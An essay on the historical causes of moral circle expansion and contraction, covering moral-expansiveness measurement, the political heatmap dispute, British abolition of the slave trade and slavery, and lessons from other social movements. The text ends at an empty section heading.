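# What has caused moral circles to expand or contract in history

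## What a moral circle is, how it is measured, and whether it has grown

A moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral consideration, meaning that their interests count for their own sake in decisions. Most people give full consideration to family and friends, less to strangers, and a little to some animals. The circle changes over time, and the Sentience Institute's *FAQ* (2021) includes the question of which factors "lead it to expand, narrow, or stay the same".

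The Sentience Institute is a think tank that launched in 2017 with a focus on farmed animals. In late 2020 it added artificial sentience, the possibility of machines that can feel. It is an interested party. It studies why moral circles change because it wants society to include every sentient being (every being capable of good or bad experiences), and it hopes advocates can learn from past changes how to bring about the next ones.

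The image of a circle is much older than the institute. Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the second century, wrote that a person's duties extend outward through their social circles and weaken with distance. He did not describe the circles growing, as Anthis and Paez note in *Moral circle expansion* (2021). (Jacy Reese Anthis is a co-founder of the institute.) The idea of a growing circle comes from the historian William Lecky, whose *History of European Morals* (1869) tried to explain why people in different periods judge the same act, such as a gladiator fight, so differently. Lecky thought that moral standards vary over time but drift in one direction. In his account, concern begins with the family, "soon the circle expanding includes first a class, then a nation", and it eventually reaches all humanity and the animals.

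In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer explained this drift by arguing that reasoning widened the narrow altruism that evolution had produced. Natural selection favours helping relatives, who share many of one's genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour. But humans also have to defend their conduct to the people they live among, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else. They need reasons that would still hold if the parties swapped places. Someone who argues this way ends up granting that their own interests matter no more than anyone else's in the group. They then have trouble explaining why the same argument shouldn't apply to outsiders, who have interests too.

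### Attitudes, conduct and law

The Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* (2023) distinguishes several meanings of "moral circle". A person's attitudinal circle contains the beings they say they care about. Their behavioural circle contains the beings they help or avoid harming. The societal circle, which the institute mainly studies, contains the beings that laws, policies and norms protect.

The attitudinal, behavioural and societal circles can move in opposite directions. Over twenty years, people in a country might come to think that chickens feel pain much as humans do, and say in surveys that this matters, while rising incomes lead them to eat twice as many. Their attitudinal circle would have expanded while their behavioural circle contracted. If parliament banned battery cages in the same period, the societal circle would have expanded too, even as more birds died. Anthis and Paez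 collect American figures that show a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour, though only as a snapshot. About 87% of adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans can, yet around 99% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of people who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5–6% since 1999.

The boundary of moral concern is also too irregular to really be a circle. Americans give bald eagles, a national symbol, a regard they give to hardly any other bird.

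Anthis and Paez say that a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if and only if some entities that had less than full consideration then have more of it now. This definition is neutral about whether the change was good. It also covers only gross expansion, ignoring losses elsewhere, so a society can expand its circle and contract it in the same decade. Net change is harder to measure because the result depends on whether we count groups or individuals. Suppose a society stops considering group A, which has 1,000 members, and starts considering groups B and C, which have 100 members each. Its circle has grown by one group but shrunk by 800 individuals.

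### Scoring one person's circle

Singer's circle had only an inside and an outside. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a measure with degrees, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Respondents sort 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, into four zones. Entities in the inner circle deserve the highest concern, and the respondent feels personally responsible for how they fare. Those in the outer circle deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. Those on the fringes deserve minimal concern and no obligation, and concern for anything outside the boundary would be "extreme or nonsensical". Each entity scores 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, from the inner circle outward, so totals run from 0 to 90.

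An invented respondent might answer like this:

| Category | Placement of its three entities | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 3 inner | 9 |
| Ingroup | 2 inner, 1 outer | 8 |
| Revered people | 3 outer | 6 |
| Stigmatised people | 3 outer | 6 |
| Outgroup | 3 outer | 6 |
| High-sentience animals | 1 outer, 2 fringes | 4 |
| Environment | 3 fringes | 3 |
| Low-sentience animals | 1 fringes, 2 outside | 1 |
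| Plants | 1 fringes, 2 outside | 1 |
| Villains | 3 outside | 0 |
| **Total** | | **44** |

That is close to the mean of 44.21 in the first sample, which consisted of 117 Americans. The order is also typical, including the ranking of villains below plants. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* (2026) reports a similar ordering among Chinese participants, from family at the core to murderers outside. But a single total mixes breadth with depth, so very different circles can have the same score. A second respondent who put fourteen entities in the inner circle, one in the outer circle and the other fifteen outside altogether would also score 44.

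The score mostly predicts how people answer other questions. People with higher scores were more willing to put global humanitarian and environmental goals ahead of national ones, and said they would be more likely to donate a kidney to someone outside their family. In another study, Crimston and colleagues asked 289 people to imagine a dictator about to wipe out a group, such as the people of their home town, prisoners, ants or coral reefs. Each person stated how many of the group would have to be at risk before they would die in its place. Higher scorers were more willing to sacrifice themselves, even after the researchers controlled for seventeen other measures, though the effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.16).

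Only one of the six studies observed what people did. Australian psychology students (89 in the analysis) could write in support of legal personhood for a captive chimpanzee named Tommy. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of doing so by 6%, or about 80% for ten points. The confidence interval ran from no effect to 11% per point, so this is weak evidence about behavior. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) later reported higher moral expansiveness in two unusually altruistic groups than in controls, which is consistent with this result.

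### The heatmap dispute

On the scale, participants can rate a dolphin highly without lowering their rating of a cousin. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, used a task that forced a trade-off. They gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" each to divide among 16 non-overlapping categories, from immediate family to all things in existence. More conservative participants tended to give more units to humans (a correlation of 0.32).

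In a second task, the same people clicked on the one of 16 concentric rings that marked the extent of their moral circle. Liberals tended to click further out than conservatives. The researchers turned the clicks into two heatmaps, which circulated as a political meme from 2024. According to Big Think's *The story behind the internet's most viral (and misunderstood) political meme*, people posted them in early 2025 in arguments over the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, as proof that liberals care more about distant things than about their own families.

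The hot spot shows where liberals drew the edge of their moral circle, not where their concern is greatest, as that reading assumes. *Moral circles* (2024), a reanalysis of the data, reproduces the instructions, which told participants that the ring they chose included every ring inside it. Someone who clicked on "all mammals" had therefore also included their mother. The original paper's caption adds to the confusion by describing the heatmaps as "indicating highest moral allocation".

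The allocation task shows a real difference between liberals and conservatives, but the 100-unit budget creates part of it. When Waytz and colleagues repeated the task with another 263 people and no limit on units, the correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to 0.14. Liberals and conservatives did not differ detectably in the total they gave to humans.

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested the meme's claim. They analysed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four online samples totalling 3,201 people, and a new sample of 899 people who both rated their moral concern and divided a fixed pool of points. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people with more concern for distant beings did not have less for close ones. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports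 that in the representative sample the two rose together. When dividing a fixed pool of 100 points, liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends. People across the political spectrum still prioritised close relationships. Ideological differences in concern for distant beings were small, often accounting for one to three per cent of the variance.

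All of this is self-reported, and nobody lost money by giving points generously. It is still relevant to contraction. People can say they care about more beings without saying they care less about those closest to them, but they have to choose whom to put first when they divide a budget, write a law about land use or spend an hour of their time.

### Has the circle grown?

Claims about growth over centuries rest on laws, practices and texts, because no survey data exist for most of that period. Kirkland (2022) repeats a common argument, which draws on the psychologist Steven Pinker, that people live in the most peaceable period in history and care more about others than they used to. The Sentience Institute instead cites legal changes such as the abolition of slavery, child labour laws and votes for women. For nonhumans, Crimston and colleagues cite Spain's steps in 2008 towards basic rights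 for great apes, and legal personhood for New Zealand's Whanganui River, which the government agreed to in 2012 and parliament made law in 2017.

The legal changes are better evidence than the decline in violence, because violence can fall for reasons unrelated to moral concern. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the example of treason, for which the United States has executed nobody in decades. This may not reflect greater concern for traitors, since a country with two oceans, friendly neighbours and the largest military in the world has little to fear from them.

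Gwern's larger complaint is that people who believe in an expanding circle list the beings that came in and forget those that dropped out. Greek cities consulted gods on affairs of state and honoured their property and wishes, which almost no modern government does. Families once tended ancestral graves and kept land in trust for the dead. In 1379 William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and provided for ten chaplains. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for Wykeham. Snakes and other animals once held sacred have lost that status. The standing of fetuses and newborns has gone back and forth, from a Roman law that required fathers to kill deformed infants, to later bans on infanticide, to legal abortion today. Gwern also lists prisoners, whose exclusion can't be explained by doubts that they exist. The US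 Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. Gwern suggests that "shifting" may describe the circle better than "expanding".

One reply is that many of these exclusions follow from changed beliefs about facts. Gwern anticipates this reply by quoting C. S. Lewis on witch trials. Lewis wrote that people who stopped killing witches because they stopped believing in them made no moral advance, just as a man isn't humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he thinks his house has no mice. By the same logic, people who stop sacrificing to Apollo because they no longer believe in him have not become callous.

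This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it applies to apparent expansions as well as contractions. The end of witch trials then no longer counts as an expansion, and arguably neither does any new concern for fish that arises purely because people learn that fish feel pain. Disbelief does not explain everything on Gwern's list. Atheists are a small minority in most countries, yet believers let builders dig up sacred sites. Nor can disbelief explain the case of Wykeham, who did exist, although it is a separate question whether a dead man has interests.

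A stricter definition would count only beings that can feel, and only where people care about them for that reason. It would exclude gods, graves and sacred cows, which worshippers honour for their holiness. This definition is reasonable for an organisation that aims to protect sentient beings. However, it cannot be used to show that concern in general has grown, because it leaves most of the losses out of the count.

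Farmed animals are a harder case. Factory farming looks like a huge contraction of the moral circle, but *The moral circle is not a circle* (Slinsky, 2019), which largely accepts Gwern's observations, argues that it probably was not one in the West, since farmed animals were already well outside the circle. This is plausible for attitudes but doubtful for conduct, because a hen moved from a farmyard to a cage is worse off even if her keeper never weighed her interests in either place. The answer matters a great deal to any count of individuals, since Anthis and Paez put the number of domestic animals, mostly chickens and fishes, at over 100 billion, compared with about 8 billion humans.

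Good evidence supports gross expansion for many groups of humans over the last few centuries, especially in law. Gwern's objection is strongest for longer periods, where the picture of steady widening depends on selective examples. Nobody can settle whether there has been net expansion without first deciding whether to count kinds or individuals, and whether to include the dead, gods and hens.

### What it takes to show a cause

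Anthis and Paez concede that economic or technological progress might have caused the improvements that came as the human circle widened, with moral inclusion merely correlated with that progress. Measured economic output was flat for thousands of years and then rose sharply in the 1800s, so almost anything that improved in that century will correlate with wealth.

A cause of an expansion is something without which the expansion would have come later, in a weaker form, or never. We can't rerun history, so the evidence has to come from comparison, for instance with a similar country that lacked the supposed cause. Singer's account, as it stands, does poorly by this standard, because people could reason all along, and that ability cannot by itself explain why change came when it did. Plato and Aristotle could reason, and Gwern asks why 2,500 years of Western moral philosophy show no steady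 widening of the moral circle to match.

The same test applies to the idea that one expansion leads to the next. Anthis and Paez observe that William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped to found Britain's main animal protection society. But he may have done both because he was compassionate. To test whether the abolition of slavery itself produced concern for animals, we could check whether animal protection came later or was weaker in places where slavery lasted longer.

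Experiments compare a group that gets a treatment with one that does not. But the Sentience Institute notes that they rarely follow behaviour over the long run or capture how people in groups influence each other. Historical cases cover both, but researchers have to argue for what would have happened otherwise. For the British slave trade, much of that argument is about whether a lack of profit would have ended the trade anyway.

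## How Britain came to abolish the slave trade and slavery

Britain ended slavery in two steps. In 1807 it banned the slave trade (abolition), which stopped British ships from carrying captive Africans across the Atlantic. In 1833 it banned slavery in most of the empire (emancipation), which eventually freed the people already held in the colonies. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), a case study for the Sentience Institute, traces the events in detail.

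In 1772 Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, ruled that a slave owner could not forcibly ship James Somerset from England to Jamaica. Many people thought the ruling had made slavery illegal in England, though Mansfield denied it. Quakers, members of a small and somewhat ostracised religious society, petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783. Parliament complimented them but did not act. In 1787 a mostly Quaker group founded a committee in London to end the trade. Thomas Clarkson, a young Anglican, became its travelling organiser, and William Wilberforce spoke for it in the House of Commons.

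Within months about one in five people in Manchester had signed a petition. After the Commons rejected abolition in 1791, some 300,000 people, by Clarkson's estimate, stopped buying West Indian sugar. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with 390,000 signatures. The Commons agreed to end the trade from 1796, but the House of Lords held its own hearings until the session ran out. These are the main votes that Anthis and Anthis list:

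| Year | House | Proposal | For–against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Commons | End the trade | 88–163 | Lost |
| 1792 | Commons | End it immediately | 109–158 | Lost |
| 1792 | Commons | End it from 1796 | 151–132 | Stalled in the Lords |
| 1796 | Commons | End the trade | 70–74 | Lost |
| 1799 | Commons | End the trade | 54–84 | Lost |
| 1804 | Commons | End the trade | 124–49 | Postponed by the Lords |
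| 1806 | Commons | End trade with France and its allies | 35–13 | Became law |
| 1807 | Lords | End the trade | 100–36 | Became law |
| 1833 | Commons | End slavery | 206–89 | Became law |

Emancipation took another campaign, because slavery did not die out as the abolitionists had expected once planters could no longer buy new captives. In 1823 they founded a society for its "mitigation and gradual abolition". Parliament asked the colonies to restrict whipping, allow marriages and give enslaved people Sundays off, but the colonial legislatures mostly ignored it. By 1830 many campaigners had given up on gradual reform. Under the 1833 act abolishing slavery, the government paid slave owners £20 million, roughly 40% of the national budget. It paid nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to go on working without wages as "apprentices" until 1838.

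### What the campaign contributed

Anthis and Anthis give the campaigners much of the credit, starting with their choice of target. Nearly all members of the London committee wanted to end slavery itself, but they campaigned against the slave trade because a bill for emancipation would have attacked property rights and overridden the colonial legislatures.

In late 1787 and early 1788, the abolitionists also put out petitions, pamphlets and newspaper letters all at once, and supporters wore medallions bearing the potter Josiah Wedgwood's image of a kneeling man in chains. Mentions of slavery in the *Gentleman's Magazine* rose from none in 1787 to 68 in 1788. The cause's best-known witnesses were freed people. Ottobah Cugoano's book against the trade went through three printings in 1787, and Olaudah Equiano's autobiography became a bestseller in 1789. Equiano toured the country with his book,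 and audiences who thought of Africans as illiterate heathens met a devout, well-read tradesman.

James Stephen, a lawyer, saw that perhaps half of the British slave trade supplied foreign colonies, and that a ban on supplying France and its allies would look like an ordinary war measure. The Attorney General introduced the bill in 1806, Wilberforce kept quiet, and few MPs turned up. The bill passed, and estimates of how much of the British trade it stopped range from a quarter to three quarters.

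Public pressure alone makes the timing of abolition hard to explain. The campaign's largest wave of petitions before abolition came in 1792, but the campaign failed that year. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, after a decade in which war and the Seditious Meetings Act of 1795 had kept most of the campaign's supporters from organising. By then, union with Ireland had brought 100 Irish MPs into Parliament, many of them sympathetic to abolition, although some defected in 1805. The new prime minister, Lord Grenville, was also committed to abolition and had influence in the Lords. Santin (2014), who analysed the parliamentary debates, suggests that the law passed when abolitionist MPs added more economic arguments to their moral case.

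The campaign still mattered, because without it there would have been no bill for Grenville to support. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, concludes that abolition would not have happened in 1807 without a well-organised movement. That seems right, but it is harder to show that particular tactics worked. Anthis and Anthis relied chiefly on *Bury the Chains*, Adam Hochschild's narrative history of the movement, supplemented by other histories and parliamentary records. A history that follows the campaigners will tend to make their choices look decisive. The case for starting with a limited target, as the campaigners did with the slave trade, rests partly on the fact that they won, even though they were wrong to predict that slavery would then die out.

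### Did slavery stop paying?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change was the main cause of abolition. He thought profits from the slave trade had helped to pay for Britain's first industries, but that those industries then no longer needed it. West Indian sugar needed protection from cheaper competitors, and the middle classes turned against the colonial monopolies that sustained it.

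Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had acted against its own economic interest. The working paper *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) collects figures that mostly favour Drescher on this point. British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and Britain's West Indian colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar in 1805. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that antislavery cost Britain about 1.78% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867, including naval patrols, compensation, lost trade and higher sugar prices.

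This is strong evidence that Britain as a whole did not profit from ending slavery. It is weaker evidence about why MPs voted as they did, because nobody in 1807 could know what it would cost over the next sixty years. MPs did know that planters were in trouble. Sir William Young, himself a planter, estimated that the net income of the West Indian colonies had fallen by half or more between 1796 and 1805. That looks more like a slump than the long decline Williams described. Planters had borrowed to expand when revolt ruined their French competitor, and then Napoleon shut them out of European markets. But even a temporary slump could have made abolition easier to pass.

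Part of Williams's argument is consistent with Drescher's figures. The West Indies could stay profitable while supplying a shrinking share of British income, because manufacturing was growing faster. Fewer people would then have had a reason to defend slavery, even if it was as profitable as ever.

### The factory owners

Figueroa and Fouka accept that point and add another. Industry also gave money and influence to people who already disliked slavery. In their model, each group in society decides whether to campaign, and it joins when

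*v* > *s* + *c*/*d*

Here *v* is how much the group values ending slavery, and *s* is the income it would lose. The cost of campaigning is *c*, which falls as more people take part. Finally, *d* is how much the group would raise the chance of success by joining. It grows with the group's power, which depends on its income.

Suppose some manufacturers put a value of 5 on ending slavery, would lose 1 from abolition, and face a cost of 1 for joining the campaign. While they are poor, their help raises the chance of success by only 0.1, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 and they don't join. Once they are rich enough to raise the chance by 0.3, the right-hand side falls to about 4.3 and they join, even though their concern for enslaved people has not changed. In the full model, planters never join, and the Quakers join first because their convictions are so strong. The manufacturers follow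 as they get richer, and their joining lowers the cost for the rest of the middle classes.

To test this, Figueroa and Fouka gathered 12,124 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 and matched them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for the period, so they used two substitute measures. The first was the share of a parish that lay over coal, multiplied by national coal consumption in each year. The second was a measure of the parish's fifteenth-century water mills, multiplied by national industrial output. With both, they compared changes within parishes over time, so lasting differences between parishes, such as in wealth or piety, would not distort the result.

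Over the period, petitions grew 19.4% more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in those with none. Adjusting for geography and location cut the coal estimate by about a third and the mill estimate by a fifth. These effects are modest, since parishes averaged little more than one petition each over the whole period. Another estimate, which used river flow and slope to predict where medieval builders would have put mills, was about twenty times larger. Figueroa and Fouka suggest reasons for the difference, such as patchy medieval records, but it leaves the size of the effect much less certain than its direction.

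Population growth alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because industrialising parishes sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights but not more in favour of slavery. The evidence is thinner for the first campaign, before 1807. The mill measure still predicts petitions in those years, but the coal measure does not reliably do so.

About 7.8% of Manchester's manufacturers signed a surviving petition from the town in 1806, compared with 0.5% of its textile workers, and manufacturers tended to sign earlier. They may have signed early because they were prominent men, not because they cared more. But among 3,463 men with entries in a national biographical dictionary, manufacturers were also unusually likely to have joined the 1787 committee's society, and only being a Quaker predicted membership more strongly.

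Figueroa and Fouka then turned to the MPs who settled the terms of emancipation in 1833. They classed an MP as antislavery if he voted at least once for low compensation and a short apprenticeship. They measured universalism, the tendency to treat strangers as well as one treats members of one's own group, by counting words in speeches. Words about harm and fairness raised the measure, and words about loyalty and authority lowered it.

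| MPs | Tied to slave ownership | Antislavery votes, other things equal | Language in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 30% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gentry | 15% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Nobility | 7% | About 10 points lower, not quite significant | Less universalist |
| Industrialists | One MP of 25 | 27 points higher | More universalist |

Income from slavery did not by itself decide how MPs voted. If it had, merchants would have resisted most, and the nobility would have resisted less than the gentry. But merchants voted much like everyone else, and the nobility leaned furthest against the antislavery side despite having few direct ties to slavery. Financial interest clearly mattered too, since MPs who owned slaves were 21 points less likely to cast an antislavery vote, although their speeches were no less universalist than other people's.

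The argument about values is the weakest part of the paper. It rests on 25 industrialists and a word-counting method designed for modern English. Reassuringly, the industrialists' universalism also shows up in debates unrelated to slavery. But when Figueroa and Fouka compared speeches within the same debate, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. Figueroa and Fouka also cannot explain why industrialists held these values. Universalism did not make manufacturers kind, since many who opposed slavery ran harsh factories.

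### Disliking slavery and acting on it

If the model is right, a shift in power can change a law without any new moral concern. Much of the British record fits this. In 1779 Granville Sharp, who had taken up Somerset's case, reported that most of the lords he had spoken to abhorred the slave trade, but they did nothing about it.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says he thinks people usually find ways to live with what they believe is wrong, so the rare cases where they act need their own explanation. For Britain, his explanation is the American Revolution. Almost every free person in the empire with any power had benefited from not talking about slavery. When the colonies broke away, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and British writers blamed American slave owners, and slavery became a political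 issue. Brown says the revolution made an antislavery movement possible, not that it caused one. Before it, any move by London to regulate slavery would have provoked a fierce reaction in the colonies, considering how the colonists reacted to a Tea Act that lowered their duties. Independence also took about half of the empire's enslaved people out of British control, as Anthis and Anthis point out, so Parliament had less to give up.

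Brown's account explains why a movement started in the 1780s better than it explains why the movement won. Political upheaval also does not always help reformers. The French Revolution frightened the British government into suppressing public meetings, opponents called abolitionists Jacobins, and the campaign stalled for years.

Brown attributes the growth of concern itself to slower changes. Lawyers had long justified slavery as a merciful alternative to killing prisoners taken in a just war, but by the mid-eighteenth century critics were treating that as a convenient fiction. Writers also came to value strong feeling as a guide to right and wrong. Brown gives these changes more weight now than when he wrote the book. They are plausible causes, but much of Europe went through them without developing a mass movement against slavery.

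The concern they produced was also limited. Wilberforce once chaired a dinner at which African and Asian guests ate behind a screen. According to Brown, none of the abolitionists thought freed people should be fully equal and able to do whatever they wanted, and nobody really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Parliament greatly expanded the societal circle by giving enslaved people legal freedom, but most members of Parliament would still have placed them near the edge of their own moral circles.

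### Revolts by enslaved people

Enslaved people also fought slavery themselves. In 1791 they revolted in St Domingue, a French colony that grew a third of the world's sugar and more than half of its coffee. In 1804, after defeating French and British armies, they declared the colony independent as Haiti.

At first the slave revolt in St Domingue hurt the British campaign. Planters blamed the abolitionists for the violence, and sugar from other colonies became so expensive that the boycott was less effective. Britain also tried to seize St Domingue, which gave it a new stake in the trade. In the longer run the revolt was more helpful, because MPs had always objected that France would take over any trade Britain gave up, and France could not do so without its richest colony. The Commons passed immediate abolition for the first time in 1804, the year Haiti became independent, but Irish MPs had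 also joined the Commons by then, so it is hard to say how much Haiti contributed.

About 250 enslaved people were killed after a revolt in 1823 in Demerara, on the South American coast. The British public was far angrier about the death of a white missionary, who died in prison after a colonial court blamed him for the revolt. At the end of 1831, the Baptist preacher Samuel Sharpe planned something close to a strike for wages in Jamaica. It grew into the largest slave revolt in the history of the British colonies, and the rebels burned more than 200 plantations. Planters attacked missionaries and burned their chapels, and the missionaries told packed halls in Britain about the attacks. Officials, including the naval commander in the West Indies, warned that more revolts would follow unless emancipation came soon.

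Anthis and Anthis write that the failed revolts seem to have had little if any positive effect on the two laws but also, inconsistently, that fear of further revolts may have "pushed politicians over the edge" in 1833. The second view has better support. Still, people had revolted for as long as there had been slavery, and a large Jamaican rising in 1760 led to no reform. In 1831, unlike in 1760, a movement in Britain was ready to use the news. A year later, an election under a wider franchise roughly halved the number of MPs with West Indian interests. The economic historian Robert Fogel thinks the emancipation bill would have passed even without the new electorate, because aristocrats had come to see it as a small concession to an angry public.

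### Would it have happened anyway?

Luck had a limited effect on when Britain abolished the slave trade. The 1796 bill lost by four votes in the Commons while several of its supporters were at the opera, allegedly with tickets paid for by slavery's defenders. Even if the Commons had passed the bill, the Lords would almost certainly have blocked it.

Brown makes the much bigger claim that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industrial machinery, and that no country abolished it independently of British example or force. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that the end of slavery was not inevitable. The costs that Kaufmann and Pape added up support this argument, since Britain spent heavily on something that economic interest did not require. The French case also supports it. France freed the slaves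 in its colonies in 1794, but the societal circle contracted again when Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. After taking Trinidad from Spain in 1797, Britain made a smaller reversal by rewriting the island's slave law with fewer protections.

There is a good case on the other side. If Figueroa and Fouka are right, industry was steadily weakening slavery's defenders and strengthening its opponents, and would have continued to do so without Clarkson's organising. Animal Charity Evaluators argues that the movement would probably have won over a similar period even if slavery had looked more valuable. Brown's claim about British influence also seems too strong. Vermont banned slavery in 1777, ten years before the London committee existed, and Massachusetts had followed by 1783. Haiti freed itself, and Chile, Central America and Mexico emancipated their slaves in the 1820s, before Britain did.

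These cases were not independent, because people, books and news constantly crossed the Atlantic. Most of the places that acted early also had relatively few enslaved people, so they show that emancipation could happen without British leadership, but not that the big plantation economies would have given up slavery. Brown himself says nobody can know how history would have gone otherwise. Some form of British abolition would probably still have come within a few decades, because many separate pressures favoured it. The near-worldwide ban is more doubtful, because France, Spain and Portugal ended their slave trades under pressure from the British navy, which might not have been used for that purpose.

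## What other campaigns and new technologies show

The British campaign against the slave trade had petitions, a boycott, friendly MPs and a slump in sugar, so that case alone can't show which of them mattered. Other campaigns had only some of these advantages. Harris (2021) compared these campaigns for the Sentience Institute in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*.

The institute had studied five movements by then: British antislavery, Fair Trade (which certifies goods from poor producers), and the American movements against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. Harris added other researchers' studies of US antislavery, antislavery worldwide, children's rights, environmentalism and climate change. Harris scored America and Europe separately for antislavery and the death penalty, which makes about ten cases.

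The institute's case studies are not a representative sample. Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, explains that the institute looked for movements resembling the one for farmed animals, especially those in which allies campaign for others. It therefore gave low priority to the US civil rights movement, the gay rights movement and Indian independence, where excluded people did much of the campaigning themselves. This choice makes sense for advising animal advocates, but it leaves a large gap in the evidence on why moral circles expand. The institute also takes no view on whether a movement's goals are good.

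### Ranking ten movements

Harris scored each movement's success on four measures: changes in institutions, changes in individual behaviour, changes in public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions it targeted. The overall success score was the average of the four. Harris also estimated how each movement divided its resources among tactics such as education, lawsuits and corporate campaigns, and calls these estimates a "rough impression".

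Harris then looked for Spearman rank correlations. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *n* is the number of movements and *d* is the difference between a movement's places in the two rankings. Harris called a correlation significant at *p* < 0.05, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

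With ten movements, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to pass the test, or 0.70 with nine. A positive correlation among ten movements passes only if the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 58 or less. For unrelated rankings, the sum would average 165. A real but moderate relationship would usually fail.

False positives are also likely. Harris scored 43 metrics, which form 903 pairs. If no metrics were truly related, testing every pair would produce about 45 false positives. Harris tested only some pairs, but even 100 tests would produce about five. Harris did not adjust for the number of tests because the analysis was exploratory. Michael St Jules, a commenter on the post, thought an adjustment would very likely leave no significant correlations.

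In Harris's correlations, movements that put more into education and changing attitudes tended to succeed more, and those that put more into corporate campaigns tended to succeed less. St Jules suggested that the corporate result might reflect when the movements were active, since antislavery and children's rights are older causes than Fair Trade and the anti-abortion movement, and companies probably have more influence now. Harris agreed, and had changed their view of corporate campaigns only a little.

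The scores are also unreliable. In 2021, Harris classed the anti-abortion movement as one of the less successful, but a year later the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion. With so few cases, rescoring one could make a correlation appear or vanish. The study of children's rights, one of the most successful movements in the set, comes from Animal Charity Evaluators' *Social Movement Analysis*. The organisation has discontinued that project because it no longer reflects the quality of the organisation's research. I would put very little weight on the correlations and rely more on the individual cases.

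### Law, shopping and publicity

Laws can change before most people want them to. Michigan banned the death penalty in 1846 and has kept the ban, even though many late-twentieth-century polls found that most people there wanted executions back (Harris, 2020, *Social Movement Lessons from the US Anti-Death Penalty Movement*). Harris also cites antislavery and anti-abortion laws that passed before people had changed their behaviour.

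A commenter from the protest group Animal Rebellion worried that a movement could win technical reforms this way and then lack the public support it needs for a change as big as a ban on factory farming. Harris guessed that bigger steps would still be possible, because public opinion often moves towards a policy once it is in place, as it tends to after Supreme Court decisions. But Harris also cited work by the political scientist James Stimson showing that the public sometimes moves against the general direction of government policy, and warned that a radical law can provoke a backlash its supporters aren't ready for.

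Evidence from the American states gives some support to both sides. Eight states abolished the death penalty in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and later brought it back. Arizona's voters abolished it by 152 votes, then restored it by a much wider margin. Harris links the reversals to an economic downturn, notorious crimes and lynchings, which people took as signs that abolition had failed. Minnesota abolished the death penalty in 1911 and never restored it, despite bills to do so every year for 14 years. Its officials' harsh response to lynchings may have helped abolition last. So an unpopular or barely popular reform can last, but it is vulnerable in its first few years.

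Campaigns aimed at shoppers have usually changed little by themselves. Marketing has made Fair Trade well known and well liked, yet certified goods remain a small share of world trade. In the United States, the "free produce" movement asked people to avoid goods made by enslaved workers, and few joined. Recycling did become common, but it takes little effort and government campaigns promoted it.

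Consumer campaigns may be more useful for recruitment. People who take part in them are more likely to take part in other activism, although they may have been more politically active to begin with. The British sugar boycott is better evidence, because it gave women a role in the abolition campaign when they were excluded from its parliamentary side.

Harris also argues that movements do better when they win over credible professionals before seeking mass support. This advice may be sound, but the historical comparisons don't establish it. European political institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices drove the recent push to suspend executions in the United States, and grassroots groups joined later. Harris contrasts this fairly successful effort with what Harris calls the grassroots state campaigns of the early twentieth century. But in Harris's own case study,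 governors actively helped abolish the death penalty in several of those states, and two of these governors were presidents of anti-death-penalty organisations. British antislavery doesn't clearly support the argument either, since mass petitioning began within months of the London committee's founding. US antislavery is hard to use as a contrast because the Civil War did so much to bring about emancipation.

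As Harris says, there is only weak evidence that publicity can make legislation harder to pass. In the institute's research on genetically modified food, for example, greater public awareness went with more negative views and with regulation that was harmful from the developers' point of view. Harris found mixed evidence in the wider research on lobbying. Much may depend on whether the public already agrees with the campaign. In a survey of 120 academics reported in Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% thought disruptive protest was effective for issues with high public awareness and support. Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest* reports that only 30% thought so when awareness was high but support was low.

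Harris recommends that advocates for future artificial minds first build a credible, professional movement, then try broader tactics when good opportunities arise. Harris expects many of the issues to be technical, which may make decision-makers less sensitive to public opinion.

### Better prisons and more prisoners

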